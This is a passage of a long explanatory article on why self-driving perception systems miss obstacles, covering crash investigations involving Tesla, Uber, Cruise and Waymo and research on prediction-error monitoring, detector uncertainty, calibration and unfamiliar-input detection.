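Unlike the truck at Williston, Herzberg was recorded in the system's log, so investigators could follow its changing classifications of her. The log also showed that its predictions were visibly wrong while the car was still moving. When a system predicts that an object will stay put and then detects it closer to the lane, it can use that prediction error, but this system discarded the history needed to interpret it.

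On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, meaning it had two sections joined by a flexible connection. No one was hurt. Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles and stated in its recall report that the software could inaccurately predict the movement of articulated vehicles.

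According to Cruise, the car had detected the bus's front section before the rear section blocked its view. The car kept predicting the bus's movement from what it expected the front section to do, even though its sensors were measuring the rear section, which was directly ahead and slowing. Because the software gave too much weight to its prediction about the hidden front section, the car braked too late. Cruise changed the software within days. Such a fix is much easier when the recorded data contain both the object and the bad prediction.

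### Gates and chains

All the vehicles in the Florida crashes relied on cameras and radar, but adding lidar may not be enough to prevent large misses. Waymo's robotaxis carry all three sensors, and in May 2025 the company recalled the software on about 1,200 of them because it increased the risk of hitting chains, gates and similar barriers. The vehicles had been involved in a series of minor collisions without injuries. Waymo had already updated the software by the time it filed the recall.

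A chain across a driveway is hard to detect even for a sensor that measures distance directly. If a lidar's scan lines are 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring lines are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so a horizontal chain two centimetres thick has roughly a one-in-five chance of lying on a line. (This treats the beams as infinitely thin. Real beams widen with distance, which raises the chance of a weak return.) At 10 metres the gap is still 3.5 centimetres. Any filter that removes isolated points as noise may also discard the few points that do come back.

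A gate is much bigger, so thin returns alone are a less convincing explanation for hitting one. The software might have detected the gate and misjudged whether it was closed, or planned a path through a gap that was too narrow. The recall establishes that a fleet with three kinds of sensor had trouble with a recognisable kind of object, but not that the detectors missed those objects.

### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

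In all these cases, investigators looked at how software handled a particular vehicle, person or barrier. NHTSA's largest current investigation of this sort instead concerns the conditions around the object. It covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and highways but requires constant supervision.

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, a decision that remains disputed. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla introduced a degradation detection system as part of the change. This software is supposed to recognise when the cameras can no longer provide a usable view and warn the driver. Unlike an object detector, which identifies what is in the road, it assesses image quality.

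NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of this software on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the more detailed stage that can precede a recall, and raised the estimate to 3,203,754 vehicles. The file listed nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

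In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until just before the crash, or both. NHTSA's examples of these conditions were glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, NHTSA wrote, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

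If FSD had been tracking a car that then disappeared from its output in a cloud of dust, the sudden disappearance could have been a warning. There would have been no such warning if FSD had never detected the car. NHTSA's summary does not separate crashes in which FSD lost track of a car from those in which it never detected one.

Five empty frames from a detector with a 90% detection rate cut even odds of a car ahead to about 1 in 95,000. If glare has lowered that rate to 10% and the system has not recognised it, the correct odds are

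(0.90 / 0.99)⁵ ≈ 0.62

or a 38% chance that a car is there. This even assumes that each frame is an independent attempt, which is generous in steady glare. The detector's output is identical in both cases. Only knowledge of the glare tells the system which calculation to use, so a missed degradation can make an ordinary object undetectable without reducing the system's confidence.

A late warning doesn't help much either. At 70 miles per hour (113 km/h), a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard needs about 92 metres to stop, so an alert about a stationary obstacle has to come about three seconds before impact. A driver who is only supervising may well take longer than a second to react.

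Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. Tesla later concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that it would have made no difference in the other six. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, so the nine crashes are a poor basis for estimating how often the problem occurs.

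### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. Several of them, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), concern how a company would find out that its software misses something. The agency asks for counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses for two versions of the degradation detector, along with the number of training examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, compared with a clear view.

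It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise. Tesla can list the conditions its engineers have already discovered, but not any that both the software and the engineers have missed.

In another request, NHTSA asks whether updates that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility changed the rate of misses. They may have raised it, since a stricter rule against false alarms can also discard a real object half hidden by fog. The agency also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Detecting glare correctly helps little if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

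In one request, NHTSA asks for the emails, test records and technical reports behind "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA describes the document as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. The letter does not disclose what the document contains, and its title is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

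Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those to 23 September. The eight include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the updates to reduce unnecessary braking. The degradation detector's error counts were still due on 12 August.

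The public may never see much of the response. In the earlier phase of the investigation, Tesla asked for confidential treatment of its entire reply to one set of follow-up questions, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In March 2026, Tesla requested similar protection for marked material about eight reported incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

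The investigation was apparently still open in mid-October. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which reports a new crash, describes it in the present tense. On 13 October, a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash is not yet evidence about its perception.

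### Sorting the cases

The cases fall into four groups according to where the processing from sensor to plan first failed. In a consistent miss, the object never enters the world model. In a tracking error, the system detects the object but fails to connect its detections over time. In a prediction error, like the one that caused the Cruise crash, the system has recorded the object and its past movement but forecasts its next movement incorrectly. In undetected sensor degradation, the sensor data become too poor to support the detector's output, but the system continues to treat them as good.

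| Case | Most likely group | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Consistent miss | Which stage failed, and whether contrast mattered |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Consistent miss, perhaps with scattered detections | How often the camera software detected the truck |
| Taiwan, 2020 | Consistent miss | Whether a rule discarded the truck as stationary |
| Waymo's gates and chains, recalled 2025 | Possibly a consistent miss | Whether detection failed at all |
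| Tempe, 2018 | Tracking error | Little, since the log was detailed |
| Cruise, 2023 | Prediction error | Little, though the account is Cruise's own |
| EA26002, opened 2026 | Undetected sensor degradation | How many lead vehicles FSD lost and how many it never detected |

The evidence is weakest in the group that matters most for blind spots. This is partly because software can't record an error it doesn't detect. The software at Williston recorded an empty road, so its log shows less about the failure than the one from Tempe, where the software recorded what it got wrong. A single crash also can't show whether a system consistently misses the same thing. The case for a blind spot in the two Florida crashes rests on their similarity and on what Tesla and NHTSA wrote about the design of emergency braking, not on a count of how often the cars detected trailers from the side.

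Tesla gave NTSB about six seconds of forward-camera video from the Delray Beach crash and a series of still images from all eight cameras. Engineers with access to the car's software could run these images through the detector again, vary the light and the trailer's position, and count the frames in which it fails to detect the truck. The miss was consistent if the detector fails across most of those variations, but darkness would be the likelier explanation if a slightly brighter image is enough to restore detection. NTSB's published account describes no such test, and the images needed to run one for Williston do not exist.

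## Using prediction error as the alarm

Before the Tempe crash, Uber's software produced prediction errors but did not use them. Jha and colleagues want to build perception around such errors, with their size as the one continuous check on whether the world model is good enough for driving.

### The case for a single check

Their argument starts with what engineers can already verify. A planner may need machine learning to choose a good manoeuvre, but conventional software can check whether the manoeuvre is safe, as long as the world model is right. Most of the remaining doubt therefore concerns the model. Jha and colleagues call their approach model-centered assurance because it focuses the safety argument on the model. (Assurance means justified confidence that a claim about a system is true.)

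The model can be inexact as long as it is "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe according to the model is also safe in the real world. It may rule out some actions that are actually safe. For example, making a parked van half a metre too wide only leaves the car less room, but if the van is missing from the model, a path straight through it could count as safe.

It is hard to know whether the model meets this standard while the car is moving and no ground truth is available. Rushby (2022) argues in *Models and their Validation and their Role in Perception* that driving itself is a poor test, because real driving decisions may expose a bad model too rarely and too late. A car can keep a badly misplaced van in its model for minutes without coming to any harm. Predictions, by contrast, can be checked against every frame, which at ten frames a second gives 36,000 checks an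 hour.

The same check also responds to faults as different as a dirty lens, an image unlike anything in the training data, a wrong speed estimate and a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. Designers don't have to list these in advance. This is probably the best reason to take the proposal seriously, since many safety mechanisms catch only faults that somebody anticipated. The design might also have helped at Tempe. It gives the accumulated model more weight than any single reading, so a change of label would not erase a person's past movement.

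### Three responses to surprise

The lower level of the design runs the loop of prediction and correction. The upper level holds background knowledge and reasoning software, and intervenes when prediction errors are large and last more than a few frames. Jha and colleagues compare the two levels to the fast and slow systems of human thought that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised.

When surprise occurs, the system can adjust its sensors, its model or the world. If reflections interfere with the radar, it can ignore the radar for a while and rely on the other sensors. If fog hides the lane markings, it can work out where the lanes are from the movements of nearby cars. If many sensors disagree with the model, it can correct the model or, in an extreme case, rebuild it from a few frames of ordinary bottom-up interpretation. It can adjust the world by moving the car, for example by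 changing lanes into the shade of a truck when a low sun dazzles the cameras.

To choose a response, the system has to guess what caused the prediction error. Jha and colleagues suggest treating a large error from one sensor, or one group of similar sensors, as a temporary sensing fault, and errors from many sensors as a sign that the world has changed. This seems sensible on average, but a blind spot can make the system ignore the only sensor that is right. If the cameras miss a trailer and the radar detects it, only the radar's readings differ from the model's predictions, so the system would treat them as a fault. At Delray Beach, ignoring the radar for half a second would have used up most of the roughly 0.7 seconds available for detecting the truck and braking.

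The main example of upper-level reasoning is a van with a bicycle painted on its rear doors. From a distance, the detector labels it a van. Closer up, the detector makes out the painting and reports a bicycle, which produces a large prediction error. The upper level uses the car's location on a freeway and the local ban on bicycles there to infer that the object is still a van.

Jha and colleagues claim that such reasoning can only make the model more cautious, but this rule doesn't, because it removes a possibility from the model. A system that reasons from the rules of the road could dismiss evidence of someone riding a bicycle illegally on a freeway, even though the rider is there. Uber's software similarly made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

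The claim fits their other example much better. When a truck blocks the view, the upper level can add a "ghost" vehicle, with a low probability of existing, to the model in the space behind the truck. The planner then avoids any manoeuvre that would be dangerous if the ghost were real. Once the truck moves away, the sensors confirm or remove the ghost, and neither outcome is a surprise.

Ghosts help with places that the system marks as unobservable. The system can put a ghost behind a truck only if it has detected the truck. When a trailer is in a blind spot, the system treats that space as checked and empty, so nothing prompts it to put a ghost there.

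### The safety argument as premises

Jha and colleagues outline a safety argument that comes down to four premises:

1. Testing during development has shown that the system does not consistently misperceive anything that matters for safety.
2. Given that, small prediction errors mean that the world model is safely approximate.
3. When prediction errors are large, the system's response keeps the model safely approximate or makes it so again.
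4. Conventional software blocks any planned action that is unsafe according to the model.

If all four claims are true, the car's actions are safe. But the architecture doesn't establish the claim that testing has excluded consistent misperception. Without that claim, a small prediction error shows only that the model's predictions match the detectors' output, as in the red car example. Jha and colleagues suggest that developers establish the claim through simulated testing.

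Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, would call the red car an undercutting defeater. An undercutting defeater only removes a reason for believing a claim, whereas a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a recording of the self-driving car hitting something missing from its model. A system with small prediction errors may well have an accurate model, but the small errors are no longer good evidence that it does.

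The argument also leaves a gap between two kinds of fault. Jha and colleagues rely on testing to find systemic faults, which affect a significant region of the possible inputs for significant periods, and on later frames to correct local ones. A detector might miss one type of trailer only from the side and only at dusk, but miss it for as long as it is in view. That fault could be too narrow for general testing to find and too persistent for later frames to correct. If it lasts three seconds at 110 kilometres per hour, the vehicle travels 92 metres.

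Even when tests have gone well, researchers must still show that large prediction errors appear whenever they should. Jha and colleagues call this a critical next step and propose introducing faults in simulation. They at least state their assumptions about perception. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of the assumptions behind guarantees for software-controlled machines, finds that safety guarantees often leave the link to reliable perception implicit.

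### Objects that vanish behind an unseen truck

Jha and colleagues illustrate their reply to the blind-spot problem with the overturned truck in Taiwan. Even if the detector fails to recognise the truck, objects the system was tracking will disappear behind it, and their disappearance will cause surprise. Rushby applies the same idea to the red car. If another car pulls in front of the red car and drops out of view, the system has a prediction error after all, so "not all is lost". In slides from July 2022, Jha and colleagues add that the upper level could infer an undetected obstacle, add it to the model and adjust the lower level to perceive it better.

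This could work well in traffic. Suppose the system is tracking three cars ahead when an undetected lorry pulls out of a side road and crosses in front of them. The cars vanish one after another, from right to left, and the model contains nothing that could hide them. If the detector normally misses each car in 5% of frames, and the misses are independent, all three will go missing in the same frame by chance about once in 8,000 frames. Several such frames in a row would be a strong sign of an obstacle. (Glare could also affect all three cars at once, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the sum suggests.)

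A single disappearance is much harder to interpret. Cars turn off, drive out of range or pass behind other detected objects, and detectors sometimes lose objects for no obvious reason. Suppose a car tracks 20 objects at a time and loses each one without explanation once every ten minutes, which makes 120 unexplained disappearances an hour. If an unseen obstacle causes one of these every thousand hours, only about one alarm in 120,000 is real, and a car that braked hard at every alarm would be undriveable.

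The obstacle also has to hide something that the system was already tracking, and hide it early enough. The truck in Taiwan was lying in the road before the Tesla arrived, so anything directly behind it would never have been on the car's list. As a car approaches, though, an obstacle covers a wider angle and can start to hide things further to the side. Suppose a truck blocks ten metres of road, centred on the car's path, and the system is tracking a stationary vehicle 50 metres beyond the truck and nine metres off to one side. When the car is d metres from the truck, the truck hides anything at that depth up to

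5 × (d + 50) / d

metres to the side. This reaches nine metres when d is 62.5. At 110 kilometres per hour, hard braking takes about 58 metres, which leaves the system 0.14 seconds to notice the disappearance, infer an obstacle and brake. At ten frames a second, that isn't enough time to confirm the disappearance in a second frame.

A pale trailer against an empty sky is harder still. At Williston, the cruise control had detected no vehicle ahead for 95 seconds, so on that record there was no car in front to disappear. The system does usually expect to find lane markings, and a trailer might hide some of those. But a camera at height h can look under a trailer whose lower edge is at height b. If the trailer is d metres away, the road remains visible out to a distance of

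d × h / (h − b)

When the trailer is 60 metres away with a metre of clearance beneath it, a camera 1.3 metres above the road can see the road out to 260 metres, except where the wheels near the trailer's ends block the view. A lane finder would detect all the markings it predicted, and the trailer would hide mostly sky, which is not on any object list.

The truck itself might have produced a prediction error. It was coming towards the car before it turned, so a system that tracked oncoming traffic could have detected it front-on and lost it when it turned side-on. That loss would be a useful alarm because nothing in the system's model would explain it. This would work only if the detector had recognised the truck from the front and the system had not discarded it as traffic on the other side of the road. At Delray Beach, the truck came out of a driveway at right angles to the highway, so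 it was probably side-on from the start.

### Predicting objects or pixels

A system that predicted the image itself could register a trailer as an error even if it hid no tracked object, because the trailer would cover sky and trees that the system had predicted. It would also register many changes that don't matter for driving, which is why Jha and colleagues prefer to use objects. A moving cloud, a shadow across the road or a shining wet patch produces thousands of wrongly predicted pixels but hardly changes a list of detected objects.

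The false alarm rate depends on how similar the errors of neighbouring pixels are. Suppose the sky has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, the trailer has 190, and random noise shifts each pixel by about 5. The difference of ten is hard to detect in one pixel, but averaging over a patch of 100 by 100 pixels reduces independent noise to 0.05, which makes the difference clear. However, clouds and automatic exposure change whole patches together, and averaging does not remove a shared error. If such changes typically shift a patch by ten levels, an alarm that goes off when a patch darkens by ten would also go off for about one in six ordinary patches of sky. With a threshold high enough to prevent this, the alarm would miss the pale trailer.

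A dark trailer would be easier to detect. Predicting distances would also help, since a lidar pulse that should reach the road at 60 metres but comes back from 40 has hit something, whatever its colour. The system wouldn't need to identify the object, but it would produce false alarms. Salay and Czarnecki note that exhaust fumes on a cold day can look like a solid object to lidar, while a camera easily shows that they aren't. Developers could also compare the two predictions and have the car brake gently for an unexplained distance and hard for a recognised vehicle. They would then have to decide how long a car may keep driving towards something it hasn't recognised.

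Rushby suggests another way to keep the object list and still get a prediction error. A second perception pipeline, with a different network and different training data, would detect hazards such as an imminent collision and feed them into the same model. An object that only the second pipeline reported would then cause a prediction error. This suggestion is in tension with the 2020 paper, in which he and his colleagues wrote that there was no reason to suppose different networks fail independently. If both networks have learned to ignore trailers seen from the side, the error is zero again.

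### Later designs and monitors

Salay and Czarnecki (2022) developed the two-level idea for a narrower task, classifying the object in an image. Their design first converts the image to a standard form to remove the effects of viewing angle and lighting. A fast network then proposes a class. If its answer is too uncertain and there is time, slower reasoning software considers other classes and runs yes-or-no checks with the fast classifiers. For instance, a bicycle with flowers tied to its frame may be hard for the network to classify, but the reasoning software can identify the flowers separately and disregard them.

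When there is no time for this, they propose passing on several possibilities at once. Suppose the network gives 0.55 for cyclist, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.05 for car. Cyclist and pedestrian together account for 95%, so an action that is safe for both will be safe at least 95% of the time, provided the network's probabilities match how often it is right. Passing on several possibilities also leaves the model more cautious than the rule that changes the label from bicycle back to van.

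Salay and Czarnecki call their work complementary to that of Jha and colleagues, and argue that not only surprise but also ambiguity and novelty should trigger slow reasoning. But they report no experiments, and their design starts with an image of an object that an earlier stage has picked out. If that stage misses the trailer, there is no image to reason about.

*Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* (Roy, Cobb and colleagues, 2022) implements the SRI group's proposal as a monitor with two layers. One layer learns which combinations of input, output and explanation were normal in training, where the explanation records which parts of the input most affected the network's decision. The other is a graph network that learns how objects usually relate in kind, size and position, so it can flag a car in the sky. The group reports that the monitor recognised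 unfamiliar and out-of-context inputs in image classification and object detection. These tests support the idea that context can expose a wrong detection. A missed detection is a different problem, because when the network misses a trailer, the rest of the scene still looks like an ordinary road.

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) came closer to driving. The researchers trained simulated drivers whose learned world model predicts a compressed summary of the next observation, a level somewhere between pixels and objects. Surprise is the distance between the model's estimate from history alone and its estimate after the new sensor data arrive. The researchers added noise, glare, delays and other faults to up to five sensors, and found that surprise grew with the amount of noise. Their method then keeps the combination of sensors that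 produces the least surprise. They compared it with three other methods across 72 combinations of driving task and fault, using 15,000 simulated steps for each data point. They report that it identified failed sensors and maintained performance as more of them failed. With one kind of noise, it roughly matched a system trained specifically on that noise.

At least one sensor was always working in these tests, and the faults corrupted the data, whereas a blind spot leaves the data intact. In fact, choosing the least surprising sensors could make a blind spot worse. Suppose history gives a probability of 0.001 that something is in the lane. The camera reports nothing, which lowers it to 0.0001, while adding the radar's echo would raise it to 0.5. On the measure that Zollicoffer and colleagues use, the camera alone produces a surprise of about 0.0007 and the two sensors together about 2.8. The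 method would drop the radar. (This reduces their model to a single yes-or-no question, but the direction of the choice is the same.)

Changing the formula for surprise doesn't solve this. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two common families. Shannon surprise is high when an observation was improbable, and Bayesian surprise is high when an observation changes the system's beliefs. If the model gives a 99% probability that the detector will report nothing, an empty report has a Shannon surprise of 0.01 and a reported object has one of 4.6. If the detector misses a trailer in the lane, the report is empty and its Shannon surprise is still 0.01. Bayesian surprise is also low, because an empty report confirms what the system already believed.

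Wang and colleagues also warn that a system becomes "stubborn" under the Bayesian measure as its data accumulate. A new reading moves an average of 100 earlier readings by about 1% of the difference between the reading and the average, but an average of 36,000 by only 0.003%. A system that learned this way would hardly register one odd frame after an hour of clear road. Their alternative measures whether the system is still learning from a series of observations how its inputs and outputs relate. They tested it on artificial data and a simulated map of pollution, so we don't yet know how it would perform in a car.

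Other monitors check a driving network's internal activity instead of its final output. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes work by Wiederer and colleagues, who attached two monitors to the same network for predicting road users' paths. One measured how common the network's internal state had been in training, and was good at detecting new kinds of scene. The other learned from examples of the network's past errors, and was better at predicting new errors. Evidently, the network can handle some unfamiliar scenes correctly and still make errors in familiar ones. But to train the second kind of monitor to predict misses, developers need examples of misses that somebody has already found and labelled.

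### What people fail to notice

Jha and colleagues present the human brain as a precedent for their design. If predictive perception works well for people, that is some reason to expect it to work in a car. But people also miss large, obvious things, and psychologists have measured how often.

In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris showed people a video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. During the video, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked across the scene for about five seconds. Of 192 viewers, 46% failed to notice, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. The gorilla was black, and 58% of those counting passes by the team in black noticed it, compared with 27% of those counting passes by the team in white. Practice at visual search doesn't prevent inattentional blindness. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013)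 asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty missed it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

A gorilla in a basketball game ought to produce an enormous prediction error. Defenders of predictive processing can reply that the brain also weights each error, as a Kalman filter does, and that attention gives some signals more weight and others less. In *Predictive Processing and Object Recognition*, Brogaard and Sørensen discuss a difficulty that other critics have raised for this account. In a 1975 experiment, Neisser and Becklen showed people two overlapping films, one of a hand-clapping game and one of a ball game, and people could follow either film and ignore the other. The films were equally clear and in the same place. If attention simply favours the signal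 that the brain expects to be more precise, it is hard to explain how people could choose which film to follow.

Whichever side is right, the experiments weaken the case for using the brain as a model for safety. Either the brain doesn't work by prediction and so isn't a precedent for this design, or it does and can still miss something in plain view. The comparison has limits, because the people in these studies were concentrating on another task, while a car can process its whole field of view at once. A system gives up some of that advantage if it directs its detectors to where its model expects objects.

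Rarity causes a different kind of miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared in their own task when people could correct their previous answer, so some of these misses may be hasty responses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also allowed corrections, using more realistic luggage images, and people still missed rare targets.

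A system that reasons correctly from prior probabilities will do something similar. Suppose a faint image is 50 times more likely if a tool is present than if it isn't. If half of all images contain a tool, the odds that this one does are 50 to 1. If only one in a hundred does, the odds fall to 50 to 99, or about a one-in-three chance, and a system that reports whatever is more likely will report nothing. This rule minimises the number of mistakes, but it is a poor one for a car, because braking for a trailer that isn't there usually does far less harm than hitting one that is. Designers can correct for this by making the system act on lower probabilities, though it will then raise more false alarms.

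Brogaard and Sørensen doubt that prediction explains how recognition begins. People can recognise a familiar scene from a glimpse of 36 milliseconds, and familiar objects in under 80, without knowing what picture is coming next. They argue that the brain first sends a coarse outline of the scene upwards before it can form a sensible hypothesis to test. That outline can't be a prediction error, because there was no prediction yet. They accept that expectation matters afterwards, and it can mislead. In one picture of a blurred street, people take a blob for a car and an identical blob, turned through 90 degrees, for a pedestrian, because those are the usual orientations of cars and pedestrians. A perception system that relies on such expectations can have trouble with a truck on its side.

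This criticism weakens the engineering proposal less than it weakens the theory of the brain. Jha and colleagues already use bottom-up interpretation to start the model and to rebuild it after a severe failure, and a designer could run it more often to keep expectations from suppressing a new object. But frames interpreted this way would still pass through the same detector. The system could recover an object that the model had led it to overlook, but not one that the detector can't find in any frame.

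## Asking the detector how sure it is

When a camera records a trailer, the detector receives the trailer's pixels even if it outputs no box for it. If an unfamiliar object leaves a trace in the network's calculations, software could measure that trace and slow the car without identifying the object. As with prediction error, nobody would have to list the possible problems in advance, and the car would need no extra sensor.

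In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), Kendall and Gal used the Williston crash to argue that perception systems should estimate their own uncertainty. They accepted the explanation that the software had confused the trailer with bright sky. They wrote that a system that gave such a mistake a high uncertainty might have made a better decision and would probably have avoided disaster.

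A detector's uncertainty can come from noise in the data or from gaps in its training. Noise, such as poor light on a distant object, causes uncertainty that remains however many examples developers collect. Uncertainty from gaps in the training data, called model uncertainty, shrinks as developers fill them. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) gives the example of a network trained only on outdoor scenes that has to interpret an indoor one.

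A network can learn to estimate noise without any labels for it. Suppose it outputs a distance and also a typical error σ for that distance. Kendall and Gal train it with a loss that amounts to

error² / (2σ²) + ln σ

If the distance is wrong by 2 metres, the loss is 7.3 when σ is 0.5, 1.2 when σ is 2, and 2.3 when σ is 10. The loss is therefore lowest when σ matches the network's actual error. But the network learns σ from its errors on training examples, and Kendall and Gal conclude that an estimate of noise alone can't identify inputs unlike the training data. To detect blind spots, developers need an estimate of model uncertainty.

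### Comparing several networks

The most direct way to estimate a detector's uncertainty is with an ensemble. Developers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and compare the outputs. The copies may differ where the training data don't determine the answer, but should agree elsewhere. A related method, Monte Carlo dropout, uses only one network but runs each image through it several times, switching off a different random set of units on each pass. Rabiee and Biswas point out that the computation required by both methods grows in proportion to the number of networks or passes.

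Suppose five networks put the probability that a patch of pixels shows a truck at 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6. The average is 0.5, and the wide spread shows that the training data did not determine the answer. If all five give 0.01, there is no spread. This can easily happen with a blind spot, because all five learned from the same labels and share any gaps in them.

Boxes from different detectors have to be matched before their confidence can be averaged. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes grouping similar boxes from several detectors and averaging their confidence so that a box drawn by only a few of them can't score highly. If two out of five detectors draw a box at 0.9 and the rest draw none, the average over all five is 0.36. A cautious planner could slow down for a 0.36, but a cut-off of 0.5 would delete the box,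 along with the evidence that the detectors disagreed. If none of the five draws a box around an object, the object gets no score at all.

### Calibration counts only boxes

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 boxes with a confidence of 70%, about 70 should be correct. To measure this, testers sort the boxes into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct boxes. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin. Developers can often reduce this error after training by fitting a correction on labelled images. If boxes with a confidence of 95% are right 80% of the time, the correction lowers their confidence to 80%.

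Calibration is useful for the boxes a detector draws, but it doesn't measure misses. Suppose a detector finds 950 of the 1,000 objects in a test set, and the 50 it misses include all 20 recumbent bicycles. It draws 1,000 boxes, each with 95% confidence, and 950 of them are right, so its calibration is perfect. The blind spot doesn't affect the calibration score because a missed object has no box, and therefore no confidence to check.

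If the test set had 500 more recumbents and the detector missed them all, it would output the same 1,000 boxes as before. The share of objects it finds would fall from 95% to 63%, but its calibration would remain perfect. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that missed detections have no associated confidence and need separate treatment.

Some misses do leave a box with a score below the cut-off, and better scores could help developers choose a lower cut-off. But *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) warns that better calibration does not guarantee a given miss rate. Road conditions can also change after developers set the cut-off. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a detector whose errors were mostly misses when researchers tested it on driving images from a different collection than its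 training images. In another experiment, on street scenes with added fog, recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate.

### Confidence that a space is empty

A planner needs to know how likely it is that the road ahead is clear, which a list of boxes doesn't tell it. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, built a detector that estimates this directly. For each point in the image, it outputs an intensity, which is the expected number of object centres per unit of area. Adding up the intensity over a region gives the expected number of objects there, and

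P(region is empty) = exp(−expected number of objects)

If the expected number of objects in a region is 0.05, the probability that the region is empty is 95%. The training loss penalises intensity everywhere in the image and rewards it at the centres of labelled objects.

The researchers tested this on 500 street images from Cityscapes, a collection recorded in German cities, with 50 randomly placed regions in each image. For regions of 1,000 pixels, the calibration error was 0.0029, compared with 0.2245 for a standard network that labels every pixel. The standard network did badly because combining its outputs multiplies the probabilities of all the pixels as if they were independent. Even if every pixel is 99.9% likely to be road, the product for 1,000 pixels is only 37%.

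However, the comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because it counts a region as empty if no object's centre lies inside it. Part of a lorry's side can therefore count as empty. When Riedlinger and colleagues required that the region overlap no object's box, the error rose to 0.084. Their detectors were also somewhat less accurate at finding and locating objects, with average precision between 49% and 55%, compared with 59% for a standard detector.

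This method at least assigns a probability to places without a box, but its training and testing both rely on labelled objects. In the Cityscapes test, the labelled objects were people and vehicles, so a region that contained only a mattress would count as empty. Averaging over random regions also hides rare failures. If a kind of object appears in one region out of 10,000 and the network never responds to it, the blind spot can add at most 0.0001 to the calibration error.

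### Inputs unlike the training data

Other methods test whether an input resembles the training data. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. An autoencoder trained on road scenes rebuilds ordinary ones well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar input. Some methods instead measure how far an image lies from the training images in a network's internal representation.

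A small object may barely change a single score for the whole image. An object 50 pixels square covers about 0.12% of a two-megapixel image. If the autoencoder's error on those pixels is 20 times the usual amount, the average error rises by only about 2%, and a change in the weather could raise it as much. Rabiee and Biswas add that such tests don't capture noise. A pedestrian in deep shadow may be hard to detect even in a very familiar kind of scene.

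Tests for unknown objects usually use a scoring function to estimate whether each box the detector draws contains a known kind of object. If the detector labels a camel as a car, the function can flag the mistake. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual test for these functions ignores objects without boxes. A widely used detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, drew no box in 59% of the pictures in one set of unknown objects and 45% in another, and the test left those pictures out of the score.

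Researchers selected these pictures from two general photo collections, COCO and Open Images, so the percentages are not miss rates for a road. Montoya and colleagues propose using human labels to count ignored objects as well. In their tests, detectors located unknown objects more easily if the objects resembled known ones, but also mistook them for known ones more often. Objects unlike anything in training were harder to locate, which is a problem for any method that starts from a box.

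### Anomaly maps over the whole image

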